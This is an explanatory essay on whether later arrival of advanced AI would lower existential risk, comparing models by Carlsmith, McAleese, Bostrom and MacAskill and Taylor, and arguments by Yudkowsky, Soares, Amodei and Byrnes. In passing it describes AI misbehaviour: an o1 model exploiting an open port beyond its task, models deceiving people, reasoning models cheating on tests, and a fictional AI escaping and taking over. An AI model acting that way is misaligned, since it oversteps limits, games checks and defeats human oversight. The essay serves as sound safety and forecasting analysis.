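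How likely people are to take such a risk depends on how many groups can build the systems, how fiercely they compete, how good their tests are and what a failure would cost them. Some of these conditions change with the time since arrival, whatever year that was. Once a few developers can build APS systems, more will become able to over time unless somebody prevents it, and a single careless developer may be enough. Other conditions depend on the calendar year. The crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX cost the company about $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. If the law made AI companies expect losses like that by 2050, they would test more carefully than they do now, which would lower the probability. But the probability would rise if computing power became so cheap by 2050 that hundreds of groups could build an APS system.

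Whether the damage grows into the disempowerment of humanity depends on how well AI systems can take control and how well people can stop them, and both will change over time. Carlsmith stresses that an AI skilled at hacking would have to get past the security in place at the time. By then, companies and governments might have AI systems that watch for intrusions. But an AI can take over an automated factory, laboratory or weapon more easily than one that needs human operators, and there will probably be more automated ones in 2060 than in 2030. Later arrival would make this escalation less likely only if better defences more than offset the effect of greater automation.

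People would also have to respond well to early failures, and their record is mixed. Nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to build fewer reactors, and scientists have held back from cloning humans. But climate change was still getting worse when Carlsmith wrote, even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to form a consensus on climate change in the 1980s. Decades of notice are therefore not enough by themselves. It also matters how quickly AI improves after the first serious failures, which is a different question from when it arrives.

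The final premise, that losing control in this way would be an existential catastrophe, is a judgement about value and barely depends on when advanced AI arrives.

Because the probabilities multiply, modest changes in several premises can have a large combined effect. As a hypothetical example, if twenty more years lowered the probabilities for alignment difficulty, damage and disempowerment by a quarter each, to 30, 49 and 30 percent, the conditional risk would fall from 7.9 to 3.3 percent. If the same twenty years raised each of the three by a quarter, the risk would rise to 15.4 percent. The conditional risk can therefore depend heavily on the date even if no single premise does.

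### Easy and hard predictions

In the introduction to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares divide predictions into "easy calls" and "hard calls" rather than multiplying probabilities. Quirk quotes two of their examples in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* You can easily predict that you won't win the lottery, even though nobody can say which numbers you will choose or which ones will come up. An ice cube dropped into hot water will certainly have melted ten minutes later, but nobody can say where each of its molecules will be.

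*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that the result of building superintelligence is easy to predict, but that its arrival date is hard to predict. The book's website gives examples of poor predictions about dates. In 1903 the New York Times suggested that a working flying machine might take one million to ten million years, and the Wright brothers flew about two months later. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so in July of that year.

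The book also claims that somebody will build superintelligence eventually, which Yudkowsky and Soares do treat as an easy prediction. Kraus's Lawfare review, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025), lists their reasons: companies are trying to build it and would profit from succeeding, AI could take over AI research and speed it up, and no law of physics keeps machines less intelligent than brains. These are reasons to expect superintelligence at some point, but they are little help in predicting the decade.

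AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) sets out the steps of their argument about what happens next. To make a modern AI, engineers start with billions of random numbers, called weights, and an automatic process adjusts these repeatedly until the outputs are good. They do not design the system part by part. Nobody can predict from the finished weights how the system will behave in a new situation, much as nobody can predict a person's behaviour from their DNA.

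The next premise is that training a system to succeed also trains it to persist. OpenAI's o1 model once had to retrieve files by breaking into computer systems, but one of the servers was down because the programmers had made a mistake. The model found an open port, started the server without being asked, and completed the task. Yudkowsky and Soares say that such a system wants to succeed, whether or not it has feelings.

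An AI's goals may differ from those its developers intended. Humans evolved a taste for sugar because sweet food contained energy, but later invented sucralose, which tastes sweet and contains none. Similarly, an AI trained to win people's approval might find, once it had enough power, that the best way to get it was to drug them. Yudkowsky and Soares think that only a tiny fraction of the goals training could produce would leave room for people to flourish. The AI could harm people without hating them, just as people destroy orangutans' forests because they want the land, though most bear orangutans no ill will.

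The last step is that humanity would lose the fight. One can be sure that the chess program Stockfish will beat any human player without knowing its moves in advance, and Yudkowsky and Soares are equally sure that a superintelligence would beat humanity. They even think an AI about as clever as a moderately brilliant person could win, because it could copy itself, think faster and work without rest.

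No step in this argument includes a year, although the first step, like the book's main claim, is limited to roughly current techniques. The book's introduction does include a vague date, in the question of what will happen if someone builds superintelligence "anytime soon".

Timing matters more to what Yudkowsky and Soares want people to do than to their argument for danger. Some campaigners would prefer to start with familiar problems such as job losses and gradually introduce the public to the subject of extinction. *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, another page on the book's website, rejects this approach partly because "time is plausibly short". The heads of AI laboratories were predicting that AIs would be better researchers than humans within one to four years. Yudkowsky and Soares hoped these predictions were wrong but said they did not know that they were.

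MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction at more than 90 percent if governments do not intervene aggressively in the near future. This is a total risk, so it depends on both the chance that someone builds superintelligence and the chance that everyone dies if they do. If extinction by other causes is negligible, the figure implies that both chances are above 90 percent without such intervention.

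Carlsmith's figures are many times lower, and the difference has very little to do with timing. One reason is that an APS system may be only slightly better than the best humans at a few tasks, while Yudkowsky and Soares mean something more intelligent than humanity as a whole. Carlsmith and Yudkowsky also disagree about how to reason. Yudkowsky has criticised arguments that multiply many probabilities, an error he calls the "multiple stage fallacy". People may not fully imagine that the earlier premises are true when they judge the later ones, and they hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so each added step lowers the total. Carlsmith took this seriously enough to test other versions of his argument, but he replied that some conclusions do depend on many things all being true. If superintelligence is like the ice cube in hot water, many paths lead to the same result, and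 multiplying a few steps along one path will underestimate the risk. But we know that ice melts in hot water because people have seen it happen countless times, and nobody has seen a superintelligence.

### Objections to the book

The Argument's review *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* agrees that a general superintelligence with its own long-term goals would probably kill everyone, but guesses that the current projects will instead produce systems that are superhuman in some respects and fall far short in others. This objection is only about arrival, so it lowers the first of Carlsmith's probabilities and leaves the others unchanged. The reviewer still thinks it outrageous that companies are trying to build a superintelligence.

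Other objections are about danger. The reviewer complains that Yudkowsky and Soares barely defend their assumption that there is "no near-term way" to build a superintelligence without long-term goals of its own. Many people who are not worried imagine a much better ChatGPT, which could help cure cancer but would have no goals of its own. If such a system is possible, superintelligence could arrive tomorrow and the book's argument would not apply to it. MIRI answers that a system able to solve long problems already has goals in the relevant sense. The reviewer answers that many companies are not limiting themselves to a better ChatGPT, though those plans could change.

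Both reviewers also doubt that alignment is as hard as the book says. The reviewer in The Argument notes that developers have trained some behaviour very reliably, since a chatbot asked for two plus two gives the right answer every time. That reviewer was as uncertain after reading the book as before. Kraus criticises the comparison with evolution because AI developers can pause, check progress, run tests and make changes, which no engineer could do with natural selection. These are objections to Carlsmith's third premise, and they would have some force no matter when advanced AI arrived.

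The reviewers disagree about whether a misaligned superintelligence would defeat humanity. The Argument's reviewer considers the case that it would the strongest part of the book, and compares humanity's plans to contain such a system to five-year-olds' plots against their parents, which fail because the children do not know what will give them away. Kraus answers that intelligence is not the same as power. Laboratories could guard their models' weights more closely, cheap AI systems could read everything a more capable one writes, and even a very clever inventor might need slow experiments to develop new weapons. Kraus's argument is also about danger, but it depends partly on when superintelligence arrives, because someone has to put the precautions in place before then.

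Kraus's third objection is that the book depicts a world that is implausibly careless about very capable AI before superintelligence arrives. In its story, an AI called Sable escapes from its developers and takes over the world. Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, when its training ends, yet the company does no real safety testing, there is no meaningful regulation and nobody suspects an AI of causing the plague that follows. By late 2026 leading developers were testing their models for dangerous abilities and publishing some of the results, which partly supports Kraus. Such tests may still miss the behaviour that matters most, so this evidence weakens the story more than it weakens the argument for danger.

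Yudkowsky and Soares reply that humanity does not respond well to shocks, and that waiting for more warnings is pointless because there have already been plenty. They compare the situation to an aeroplane with an even chance of crashing, which people should ground before asking engineers to investigate. The Argument's reviewer thinks they fail to show why people could not learn more first. Researchers understand much more about how AI could be dangerous than they did five years ago, partly because they have caught AI systems trying to deceive people.

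Kraus also suggests using each generation of AI to help make the next one safe. Yudkowsky and Soares object that researchers can safely test only systems too weak to kill everyone, and that relying on the same methods for a stronger system would be like sending a spacecraft to Mars after testing it only on Earth. Kraus replies that this assumes a sudden jump between the last safe system and the first lethal one, which nobody has shown to be likely. Without such a jump, the method might work, but developers would need time to build, study and correct several generations of models first. They could do much more of this if superintelligence arrived in 2045 than if it arrived in 2028.

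## How time to prepare links danger to the date

Testing and correcting successive models takes years, and so does other safety work. Universities have to train researchers, and governments have to write laws, hire qualified inspectors, and reach agreements with rivals. The most direct link between the arrival date and the danger is that later arrival leaves more time for all of this. The link is causal, so a deliberate delay could also lower the risk, though it is hard to say by how much, and waiting has its own dangers.

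### Weighing AI against other dangers

McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, asked which arrival date for advanced AI would leave humanity with the lowest total risk. He used the distinction between state risks and step risks from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A state risk comes from remaining in a vulnerable condition, and it accumulates over time. For example, each year in which people cannot deflect a large asteroid carries a small chance of an impact, so two centuries carry about twice the risk of one. A step risk comes from a single event, such as the launch of the first superintelligence. The risk ends soon afterward, because by then the catastrophe has either happened or not.

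In McAleese's model, an aligned superintelligence would end the other risks, since it could deflect an asteroid or prevent a war. Waiting therefore lets those risks build up while the step risk from AI falls. The best arrival date depends on how quickly the step risk falls compared with how quickly the other risks build up.

Based on little evidence, McAleese put the risk from a superintelligence built in 2022 at 50 percent. The philosopher Toby Ord had put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at about 10 percent, but that figure took into account a serious effort to prevent one. McAleese thought the risk might be 90 percent or higher with no alignment research at all. Researchers had done some by 2022, so he chose a figure between the two.

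McAleese then had to guess how fast research would reduce the risk. Researchers solve the easiest problems first, which should slow progress. But more people join the field each year, and their experiments become more relevant as superintelligence gets closer, because they can be more confident that they are studying the right sort of system. He assumed that these effects roughly cancel out, so that each year of work lowers the risk by about one percentage point. Alignment would then take about fifty years to solve.

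Both numbers are guesses, and McAleese calls them very uncertain. On his schedule the risk would be about 46 percent in 2026, but nobody can check whether four years of research have lowered it by four percentage points. He argued that rough figures are good enough because some of the risks he wanted to compare are hundreds of times larger than others.

That is true of the state risks. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at about 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage. He put it at 1 in 10,000 for natural pandemics and another 1 in 10,000 for asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural causes combined. These add up to about 0.3 percent a century, or 0.003 percent a year, roughly 300 times smaller than the one percentage point a year that McAleese expected from alignment research. McAleese concluded that if these were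 the only other dangers, humanity could delay superintelligence for a thousand years without adding much risk.

New technologies pose a bigger risk. Ord gave engineered pandemics a 1 in 30 chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century, unforeseen human-made dangers another 1 in 30, and other human-made dangers 1 in 50. Together these come to about 8 percent. Like AI, they are step risks, so they depend on when somebody invents a particular technology, and nobody knows how the risk will be distributed across the century. If it were spread evenly, it would add about 0.08 percent a year.

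Suppose that superintelligence is ready now, with a 50 percent risk, and that governments hold it back for ten years. By McAleese's estimate, research during the delay lowers the risk at launch to 40 percent. Over the same decade, the other dangers have slightly less than a 0.9 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Humanity therefore has a 99.1 percent chance of reaching the launch and a 60 percent chance of surviving it, or a 59.5 percent chance of surviving both the wait and the launch. The other dangers add only half a point to the total risk, which still falls from 50 percent to 40.5 percent.

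McAleese estimated that waiting would do more harm than good if each year without superintelligence raised the other risks by more than about 1 percent. The exact threshold is higher while AI is still very dangerous, because AI would sometimes have destroyed civilisation anyway if a war had not done so first. For the ten-year delay to be a mistake, the other dangers would need about a 17 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within the decade. Their chance over the whole century is about half that by Ord's figures.

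The conclusion would also hold if alignment research were much less productive than McAleese guessed. Even if a year's work removed only a twentieth of a point of risk, the ten-year delay would still remove about as much risk as it added. The conclusion would fail if research made no difference, or if the delay made AI itself more dangerous. McAleese mentions that this could happen if a war destroyed the cooperation that safety depends on, or if cheap hardware let many more groups build a superintelligence. He also expects each additional year of alignment research to reduce risk by less, so that at some point another year of waiting would add more risk from other technologies than it removed from AI.

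### When safety progress is fast, slow or absent

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, uses a curve where McAleese used a straight line. In his basic model, each year of safety work removes a fixed proportion of whatever risk remains. Let p₀ be the probability of catastrophe if someone launches a superintelligence immediately, and let g be the proportion that a year's work removes. Then

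**Risk at a launch after t years = p₀ × (1 − g)^t**

Bostrom writes the same thing as p₀e^(−rt), where r = −ln(1 − g). If the risk starts at 50 percent and research removes a tenth of it each year, it is 45 percent after one year, 17 percent after ten and 6 percent after twenty. The risk falls by five points in the first year but only two in the tenth, so the formula includes diminishing returns. With g at 2 percent, the risk after ten years is 41 percent, which is close to McAleese's figure. Bostrom works out the results for seven values of g, from zero to 99 percent a year, but does not try to estimate g itself.

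Bostrom looks for the launch date that gives people the most years of life, and he counts only people who already exist. This approach, which philosophers call a person-affecting view, gives no weight to the future generations who would never be born if humanity died out. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live without superintelligence. He also assumes that after a successful launch, new medicine would keep everyone's annual risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Each year of waiting therefore loses many years of life, because about one person in forty dies before the launch and misses the chance to live that long.

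*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes a table of the best times to wait before launching a superintelligence. If the risk starts at 50 percent and research removes a tenth of it each year, the best wait is 9.4 years, and the risk at launch is still about 19 percent. If research halves the risk each year, the best wait is only 3.9 years, and if it removes 99 percent a year, just under 12 months. But if research removes only 1 percent a year, it is best to launch at once.

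Very fast and very slow progress on safety both favour an earlier launch. When progress is fast, the risk soon becomes so low that further waiting loses more lives than it saves. When it is very slow, people die waiting for an improvement that hardly comes. Waiting longest is best when progress falls between these extremes. A person's preferred launch date therefore doesn't show whether they think time makes AI safer. Someone who wants to launch within a year may think that research will remove almost all of the danger by then, or that it will never remove much.

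If g is zero, the formula gives a risk of p₀ in every year, so a superintelligence launched in 2077 would be as dangerous as one launched in 2027.

If waiting brought no safety, the size of the risk would still affect what people should do. Waiting would cost lives, so Bostrom's basic model favours launching immediately if the risk is below about 97 percent and never launching if it is above that. The choice also depends on how much people care about the distant future. If they value each year of life 3 percent less than the year before, the best choice at a constant risk of 50 percent changes from launching immediately to never launching, even though the danger is the same.

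Many readers objected to the restriction to existing people. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit pointed out that besides long and healthy lives, people alive today want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom replied that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, and that he was working out the consequences of one part of a more complicated morality. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, still read Bostrom's paper as an argument for rushing and called that position abhorrent. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* says that it does not support any particular policy.

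The restriction affects how long Bostrom thinks people should wait, but not his formula for the risk. Someone who cares mainly about future generations can accept the same formula and want a much longer delay, because a few decades of ordinary deaths matter little compared with the loss of everyone who might ever live. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be worthwhile from this wider perspective if they lowered existential risk.

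### Dangers other than takeover

McAleese and Bostrom each use a single number for the danger from AI. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by the philosopher William MacAskill and Mia Taylor, separates the risk of AI takeover from other ways the future could go badly. It compares three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045.

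In the 2027 scenario, one of today's leading American companies probably develops very advanced AI first, in a world much like the present one. Governments have made no binding international agreements about it, and the United States spends little on safety research. By 2035, governments and companies have had another decade to get used to AI, though a different company, a government project or China may have taken the lead. By 2045, China and the United States are about equally likely to be ahead, and safety researchers have had nearly twenty more years to learn and raise money.

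MacAskill and Taylor think the overall risk of an AI takeover is quite likely to be lower in the later scenarios, though they give no figures. More people and money would go into preventing a takeover, and researchers would benefit from 8 to 18 more years of progress in fields such as mathematics and cybersecurity, perhaps with help from AI. They also expect AI to improve less abruptly if it arrives late. They hold this view despite noting that current AI methods might be unusually safe and that a later system is less likely to use them.

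More time to prepare need not reduce the other dangers. A handful of people might use AI to take control of nearly all the world's resources. There might be a great war or an engineered pandemic. The people who end up with power might have bad values, or humanity might settle too early on mistaken ones. The note lists these dangers and gives each author's estimate of the chance of avoiding each one, assuming that AI does not take over and that humanity has avoided the dangers higher on the list.

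| Chance of the good outcome | Taylor: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| People with good enough values have power | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| No failure to reflect or to cooperate | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
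| Value of a future without takeover | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

The bottom row is the product of the four percentages above it. (Taylor's figures for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, not the note's 0.14, but 2045 is her worst date either way.) MacAskill and Taylor assume that the future is worth very little unless all four things go right, so a value of 1 would mean that they certainly will. Both rate 2035 highest. Their estimates of how good the future is likely to be differ by a factor of about four, mostly because MacAskill sets a stricter standard for good values, so the comparison between dates is more informative than the size of any one number.

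Taylor's estimates put the risk from concentrated power at about a quarter for both 2027 and 2045, but the main source of the risk shifts from the United States to China. For 2027, she gives the United States an 85 percent chance of a decisive lead over every other country and a 22 percent risk that a small group then seizes control, for a combined risk of about 19 percent. She gives China a 10 percent chance of such a lead, with a 50 percent risk of extreme concentration, which adds 5 percent. By 2045, the American risk falls to between 2 and 3 percent because a decisive American lead is less likely and American institutions are better prepared. The Chinese risk rises to 25 percent because a decisive Chinese lead is five times as likely as in 2027.

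This result depends heavily on the assumption that a Chinese lead would be much worse than an American one. If Taylor had given both countries the American figures for a seizure of power, the total would have fallen from about 21 percent in 2027 to 6 percent in 2045, and later arrival would look much safer.

The risk of war and pandemics is closer to what McAleese had in mind. MacAskill and Taylor both think that a longer wait exposes the world to more of this risk. Between 2027 and 2045, one lowers the chance of avoiding such a catastrophe by two percentage points and the other by three. Ord's figures, if spread evenly over time, would add about 1.6 points of risk in 18 years. The estimates are not quite comparable, since MacAskill and Taylor include disasters that humanity survives in a worse condition, but both sets imply that waiting adds little risk of this kind.

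MacAskill and Taylor call several of their numbers "illegible guesses", and they say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have made 2027 look best. They had expected later dates to look better, and the calculation made them less sure. They consider the numbers less important than the general point that someone choosing between dates has to consider both how likely a takeover is and what the future would be like without one.

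Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of takeover is 40 percent if AI research becomes fully automated in 2027, 20 percent in 2035 and 10 percent in 2045. Multiplying Taylor's values by the chance of avoiding takeover gives about 0.13 for 2027, 0.22 for 2035 and 0.13 for 2045. The takeover risk is three quarters lower in 2045 than in 2027, yet on her figures the future is worth no more. The definition of existential catastrophe used here includes permanent dictatorship, so the total danger from AI can stay the same or even rise while the risk from misaligned AI falls.

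### What an extra year is worth

In all these estimates a later date allows more safety research, but the amount of useful work done in a year can vary greatly. If the field grows, later years will contain more. MacAskill and Taylor say that the effective altruism movement, which supplies much of the money and many of the researchers for AI safety, has grown by 10 to 25 percent a year. If safety research grew by 10 percent a year, the next 8 years would contain about 11 years of work at today's rate. The next 18 years would contain about 46, which is four times as much work in a little over twice the time. But growth might stop, and discoveries will not necessarily increase in proportion to the number of researchers.

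Researchers also need to study the right kind of system. McAleese warned that experiments on the wrong kind may teach them little that applies to superintelligence. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, makes a similar point in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Trying to solve their alignment problems, he writes, was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models are very informative and that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

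If Amodei is right, McAleese's straight line is wrong, because the years just after 2022 each removed less than a point and a year now would remove more. Amodei has an interest in this conclusion, since his company spent those years building more capable models. But McAleese also expected research to become more useful as superintelligence approached, and Bostrom makes the same assumption in a more detailed version of his model.

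In that version, safety progress is moderate until AGI exists, because researchers can study only its predecessors. Once they have the real system, they can test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. Bostrom calls the result a "safety windfall". He expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, a return to the earlier rate for several years, and then almost no progress. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then wait a few months to a few years before launching it widely.

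People gain ten years to prepare whether AGI arrives ten years later than expected or developers hold back a finished system for ten years, but in the first case researchers spend those years without the system they most need to study. Other preparation depends less on having the system. Legislators can give inspectors the right to enter AI laboratories, and diplomats can agree on how to verify a treaty, before anyone knows exactly what the laboratories will build.

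Rivals can also cut the extra time short. Suppose the leading company is four months ahead and decides to wait a year. Unless the second company waits too, the pause delays superintelligence by only four months, and the company that builds it may be less careful. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it needs no new authority to enforce it and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that the current leader is only a few months ahead.

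A pause that covers a whole country or the whole world could last longer, but Bostrom lists many ways it might backfire. If it came too early and seemed pointless, people might refuse to pause again when it mattered. If it exempted national security, the work might move into secret military projects with less oversight. Hardware might also keep improving during the pause, and more groups could build a superintelligence when it ended. McAleese worried that the smaller groups might have no safety staff.

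### A waiting period between models

In November 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk from AI depends on how carefully people train, inspect and restrain their models, and is not a fixed chance of disaster. He said developers must slow down enough to do this work properly, a policy that makes sense only if extra time reduces the danger. He opposed a full pause, partly because he did not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first.

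Under Amodei's proposal, a company that had trained a model significantly more capable than earlier ones would have to wait before using it to improve its successors. He suggested an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could make much longer. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait as a first step and might extend it. A company could still test the new model during the wait. In that respect the rule resembles Bostrom's pause after AGI arrives, but on a much smaller scale and between one model and the next.

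Eli Lifland of Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project estimated how far the wait would move the dates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). He assumed that the rule began in January 2027 and applied to every model improvement, however small. A wait of 60 to 90 days would then delay the full automation of AI research by about 2 months and the automation of nearly all office work by 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about 2 and 4 weeks, respectively. These are median estimates, and Lifland stresses that they are very uncertain.

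How much a two-month wait lowers the risk depends on how fast safety research is going. At McAleese's rate of one percentage point a year, it would lower the risk by about a sixth of a point. If the risk is 50 percent and research removes a tenth of it each year, the wait would lower it by about 0.9 points. But if research during two months with a new model removed risk at a rate of 90 percent a year, one of the rates Bostrom considers, the wait would lower it by about 16 points. The case for short waits therefore depends on researchers being able to learn a lot from each new model in the first few weeks.

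Anthropic had also just postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to the Straits Times. Amodei said the delay let the company move staff to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. This small example supports the assumption that developers will do useful work if they have more time. It is weaker evidence about alignment, since a company can make its computers much more secure without learning whether a model's goals are the right ones. The postponement may have barely changed the arrival date, because research continued in the meantime. Lifland's model gives a delay to dangerous abilities of only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low.

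Most critics who share Amodei's view that time helps think he asks for far too little of it. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Even if models took six more generations to reach a dangerous level, as he supposes for the sake of argument, the waits would add up to only 84 days.

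Lifland welcomes the waiting period but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He argues that the American lead over China is much shorter than that, so the United States would probably need an international agreement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts Amodei's reply that America is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China down, but disagrees with him about whether good engineering and moderate caution would be enough. A lead of a few months might provide most of the safety that time can offer if they are enough, but no country or company has a long enough lead to solve alignment alone if it takes anything like McAleese's fifty years.

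## How the kind of AI that arrives links danger to the date

If AGI arrives later, people have more time to prepare, but it may also be a different kind of AI. If improving large language models is enough to reach AGI, it will probably come soon, because companies already know how to build these models and spend enormous sums on them. If AGI needs a method that nobody has invented, it will probably come later. The method also affects the danger, because different methods give a system its goals in different ways. The danger can therefore be correlated with the date even if nobody does any useful safety work in the meantime.

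Let q(t) be the probability that AI arriving in year t is a language model or a close descendant of one. Let r₁ be the conditional risk from a language model and r₂ the conditional risk from AI of a new kind, and assume for simplicity that neither changes over time. Then

**Risk if AI arrives in year t = q(t) × r₁ + (1 − q(t)) × r₂**

AGI that arrived in 2028 would almost certainly be a language model, but nobody can say what kind of system it would be in 2060, so q(t), the probability that AGI arriving at date t is a language model, falls as the date gets later. If language models are more dangerous than the alternatives, a later arrival lowers the risk, and if they are safer, it raises the risk. Two people who agree about when AGI will arrive could therefore still disagree about whether a later arrival would be less dangerous.

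### What a model learns from human text

A language model learns to predict human text in a stage called pretraining. Engineers then adjust how it behaves in post-training, often by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. Before language models, many researchers worried about machines that would follow instructions too literally, with terrible results. A model trained on millions of examples of people asking for things and getting them rarely makes that mistake.

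An early essay, *Success without dignity*, suggested that pretraining might give an AI humanlike concepts, such as doing what its supervisor hopes it will do. The same text would also teach it the concept of fooling the supervisor. The essay expressed hope that an AI of about human ability would find it hard to fool people who carried out even basic checks. A model that understands people well may still not do what they want, and much depends on which of the two concepts its training strengthens.

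Experience with language models has made some researchers less worried. *How hard a problem is alignment* attributes its author's lower estimate of the risk mainly to the properties of these models and to progress in aligning them. The author still guesses that only 10 to 20 percent of the work is done and does not expect the rest to be finished in time. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, written for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub (2025) called most current models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones. Given the choice, evhub would probably pick the considered values of Claude 3 Opus, an older model, over those of an average human. These views are reassuring about r₁ but much less so about r₂.

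### Byrnes's case that the next method will be worse

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AGI safety, has argued that the method that produces AGI will be far more dangerous than language models. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he predicted that language models would never reach AGI and that their successor would arrive in "probably 5 to 25 years", or between 2030 and 2050. By his demanding standard, an AGI should be able to write a business plan, found a company and build it up to a billion dollars in annual revenue with no human help. He points out that groups of people can do this without outsiders assigning them tasks.

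Byrnes's evidence that a better method exists is the human brain. The cortex, its outer layer, has about 100 million similar units, and Byrnes thinks they all run more or less the same learning procedure. That procedure can't be very long, because its instructions have to fit in the human genome. Yet it let people invent farming, computers and rockets, which have little to do with survival on the African savannah. Nobody has discovered the procedure yet. Byrnes calls an AI that used it "brain-like AGI". He does not mean a copy of a particular brain, or an AI that necessarily has human drives.

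By early 2026 Byrnes had stopped saying that language models would plateau. He instead compared them to chess programs, which keep getting better at chess but will never match people at everything. Progress since then counts against another part of his forecast, that language models would remain research tools in the same class as search engines and code editors. In 2025 he had mentioned the Riemann hypothesis as a famous prize that nobody had claimed, and in November 2026 a proof produced with AI settled it. The proof makes his claim that language models will fall short of AGI harder to believe, but it does not refute it, because proving a theorem is a different task from running a company for years.

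Byrnes (2025) makes the argument about danger in a second post, *Foom & Doom 2*, which says that language models get nearly all their abilities by imitation. They write proofs because people write proofs, and they also pick up human habits and manners. We can usually assume that a person's nice behaviour isn't the first step of a ruthless plan, and Byrnes thinks the same assumption is reasonable for most language models so far, because they are copying people.

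In one of Byrnes's examples, you see a man named Ahmed standing in a queue. You learn that he wants ice cream and that queueing is how to get it, but you will join him only if you want ice cream too. Someone without social instincts would treat everything about other people this way, as information useful for getting what they already wanted. Most people also feel sorry for Ahmed if he looks sad, or want to fit in with him if they admire him. Byrnes thinks these reactions come from rewards that evolution built into the brain and are not a natural result of intelligence. An AI that learned everything from rewards, but had none like these, could understand people perfectly and still treat them as a resource to exploit, and it would be kind only as long as kindness helped it get what it wanted.

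Engineers might try to write a reward function, the code that scores what an AI does, so that kindness is rewarding in itself. Byrnes, who is working on this, guesses that the human genome does it with the equivalent of a few dozen to a few hundred lines of code, but nobody knows what those lines are. Engineers could instead reward behaviour that looks good to human judges, but Byrnes argues that an AI that avoids getting caught doing bad things would then score as well as one that avoids doing them.

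He also expects a brain-like AI to keep learning while it works, as people do. Its plans and ideas, and perhaps its goals, would change after its developers had finished testing it. Suppose it had spent six months working out a strategy for a new company. A weaker AI that the developers trusted could not check one decision in a thousand, because it would lack what the stronger one had learned in that time. To judge a single decision, it might have to redo most of the project.

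The new method might also be hard to regulate. Byrnes guesses that people could train a human-level system from scratch on something like one gaming graphics card. In that case, tens of thousands of groups around the world could build such a system, and governments would gain little by watching the largest data centres. He also expects the new AI to improve extremely fast, but this claim about takeoff speed is separate from his claim about the system's motives, and either could be false while the other is true.

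Early in 2026 Byrnes put the probability of doom at about 90 percent. Even so, he doesn't want companies to rush to AGI with language models before brain-like AGI, the more dangerous kind, arrives. He doubts that they could get there, and he thinks that if they did, their models would then invent brain-like AGI. He also argues that a language model could probably reach AGI only by losing the features that make today's models safe, and this reason applies even to people who reject the rest of his view.

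To explain this, Byrnes sorts a model's behaviour after pretraining into three parts. Most of it is sincerely nice, a little is nice only until an opportunity to do harm comes along, and the rest is grumpy or incoherent. Training on human approval removes most of the third part but can't separate the first two, because they look the same. Developers then reward the model for completing tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematical problems and programs that must pass a test. This selects for success by any means, and Byrnes thinks it enlarges the second, ruthless part. As evidence he cites users' reports that newer "reasoning" models lie and cheat more than older ones did. Some of that behaviour came from faulty tests that models could pass by cheating, which developers can fix.

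Byrnes would still prefer AGI to arrive later, other things being equal, because researchers can study brains now and might work out a safe reward function in time. He thinks r₂ is high today but could fall with preparation. He also thinks people should do much the same things whether superintelligence is 5 or 25 years away, since either is soon enough to plan for.

### How separate the methods would be

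Much of the response to Byrnes concerns whether AI would change from one method to the other. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, accepted in the comments on *Foom & Doom 2* that the two kinds of AI could be very different to align. Byrnes had compared brain-like AGI to MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and video games by playing them instead of studying human play. Greenblatt answered that many current safety techniques would work on either kind, such as training a system on human feedback, inspecting its internal workings, and restricting what it can do in case it is misaligned.

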